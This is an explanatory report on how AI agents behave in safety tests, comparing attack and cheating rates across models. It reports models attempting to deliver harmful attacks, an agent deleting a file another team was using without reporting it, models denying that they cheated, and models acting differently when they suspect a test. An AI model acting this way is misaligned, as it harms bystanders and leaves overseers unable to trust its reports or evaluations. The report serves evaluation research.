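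Lack of connection can't fully explain the attacks, because some models wrote about the harm and then attacked. A direct test would be to ask Mythos 5 whether the attack is wrong, leave its answer in the summary, and let it continue. If the attack rate fell sharply, the problem would mostly be that the question hadn't come up. The edited summaries were close to this test because they gave the model the facts, and they made no difference.

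On the bleakest reading, Mythos 5 gives harm to a stranger very little weight compared with finishing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. When Mythos 5 failed to complete an attack, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles and seldom mentioned that attacking would be wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver harmful code in these scenarios, but it too mainly cited obstacles. Like Kant's grocer, who charges fair prices because it is good for business, it did the right thing for a reason that had little to do with anyone else's interests.

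Yet if Mythos 5 were simply indifferent, its excuses would be odd. Ray, the psychopath who took the widow's savings, didn't need to persuade himself that she wasn't real. The excuses may mean that harm to real people carries enough weight in the model's reasoning that something has to cancel it. They may also be a by-product of training. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them complete the task, though they didn't have access to the training details that could confirm this.

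An honest mistake is the least likely of these explanations. The other two are hard to tell apart, but which one is true may not matter much for judging the model's conduct. We wouldn't say that Joan cared about Pat if she showed concern only when asked about it. If Mythos 5's concern for strangers appears in its answers and almost never in its actions, that concern doesn't make the model considerate.

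### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Gray Swan, a security company, also tests AI agents on more ordinary work than hacking. Its public record of safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, includes the share of runs in which an agent cheats. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

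OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the highest rates, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan also does private testing for AI companies, but says it pays for the public tests itself and keeps full editorial control (Gray Swan, 2026).

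Capable models might seem to behave better. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, measures general capability by giving agents real jobs from freelance websites. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic now do passable work on about a fifth of these jobs, up from 2.5% for the best agent a year earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic also made the seven models that cheated least in Gray Swan's test.

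But these companies may also train their models harder against cheating. If they do, capable models will cheat less than others even if capability itself has no effect. The tracker's cheating test covers 20 models from far fewer companies, and models from one company have much of their training in common, so they are not 20 independent pieces of evidence. Comparing models from the same company is a little better, but the results point in both directions:

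| Models compared | Capability | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 is more capable | Tried to deliver an attack in 8% and 60% of AISI's simulated runs |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Rises with each model | Tried to deliver an attack in 0%, 7% and 32% |
| Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 | Probably similar | Tried to deliver an attack in 60% and 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon | Gemini 4 Neon is probably more capable | Cheated in 62.8% and 8.0% of Gray Swan's runs |

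In the first two rows, more capable models behaved worse. This may be partly because they could overcome obstacles that stopped the weaker ones. The last two rows show large improvements, which are hard to explain by capability alone.

Other tests also suggest that training matters. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models and found cheating rates from 0% to 13.9%, which varied with the training that followed the initial stage. An earlier AISI study, quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, concluded that training techniques, "not just raw capability", substantially shape cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that three successive OpenAI models in that study, with 475 runs each, all had cheating rates between 11% and 15%. Differences that small could be chance.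 To separate the effects of training and capability properly, a developer would have to train the same starting model in different ways, and train stronger and weaker models in the same way.

### What to observe instead of moral talk

An evaluator could start by testing whether an AI agent behaves well when it has to give something up to do so, usually a higher score or a finished task. Gray Swan's scenarios do this by making cheating the easier option. But an agent may behave well only because it expects cheating to fail, as GPT-5.5 mostly seems to have done. Making cheating gradually easier and measuring whether the agent cheats more often would help. Even then, the result would show only what the agent prioritizes, because giving something up may not be hard for a machine.

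Evaluators can also learn from how an agent responds to correction, especially if they only point out the harm and leave the agent to decide what to do about it. An agent that stops when ordered to may just be obedient, so evaluators should also check whether it tries to put things right. In AISI's replays, models that gave up the attack typically didn't undo what they had already done to the developer. According to The Next Web, most models that cheated in AISI's earlier study wouldn't admit it when asked. Joan, by contrast, brought Pat a biscuit. But a model's developer can train it to apologise and repair damage in familiar cases, so evaluators need to test it in new ones.

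Good conduct in one setting may not carry over to another. Gray Swan puts GPT-6 Astra among the models that cheat least, with a rate below 10%, yet in AISI's scenarios it tried to deliver an attack in 32% of runs. It wrote in its working 89% of the time that the responses it was getting in those scenarios were fake, so it may have treated the two tests differently. Even tests of the same behaviour can produce different rankings. IT Brew reports that on CheatBench, another test of cheating, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, cheating in 11% of cases, and the next best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, cheated in 39%. Any OpenAI model in that test must therefore have cheated in at least 39% of cases, although OpenAI's models take the top four places in Gray Swan's ranking, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. A user who relied on only one of these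 rankings could easily choose the wrong model.

We would learn most from observing agents that don't know they are being tested, just as staff would learn most about Joan by finding out what she does when she is alone with Pat. Such observations are getting harder to make. In only 2% of AISI's scenarios did Mythos 5's working mention that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend). Later Anthropic models behaved much better in these scenarios but also suspected such a test far more often. Anthropic thinks better training may explain some of the improvement, but AISI says it can't rule out that the newer models behaved better only because they noticed the test.

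Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, responded to this problem by using scenarios that models could not reliably distinguish from real use. Evaluators will have to keep improving such scenarios as models get better at detecting them. Evaluators also read models' written reasoning for signs of suspicion, but the model produces that reasoning too and may leave out what matters. Developers can also examine records of real use. OpenAI did this and found that in 0.76% of its own staff's traffic, a model's reasoning treated the situation as a simulation. A model that behaves worse when it treats a situation as a simulation could therefore also harm people using it for ordinary work.
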